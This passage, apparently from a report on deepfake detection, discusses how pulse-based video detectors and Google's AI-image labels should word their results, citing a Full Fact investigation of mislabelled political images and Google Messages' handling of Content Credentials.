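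A single score from "real" to "fake" doesn't show this difference. The detector's makers could limit the score so that a missing pulse raises suspicion but a detected pulse never lowers it below the starting point. Otherwise, when a newsroom combines several detectors, an inherited pulse may cancel out good evidence of a fake.

Reporting the likelihood ratio is also safer than reporting a probability, because the probability depends on how common fakes are among the videos the user checks, and the detector's makers don't know that.

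The wording of a result should also match what the test can show. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that a Google detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even when such a label is correct, it covers both an invented scene and a holiday photo with a lamp post removed.

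Google Messages takes a more cautious approach with Content Credentials. Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app shows a file's recorded history without calling the file real or fake, and shows no history if the file has no credentials. A pulse test could use similarly limited wording: "We found a pulse. Face-swapped videos can also have one, so this does not show that the video is real." If the test found no pulse, the result should state how often that happens in real videos of similar quality, and which generators and versions the test's makers tried.
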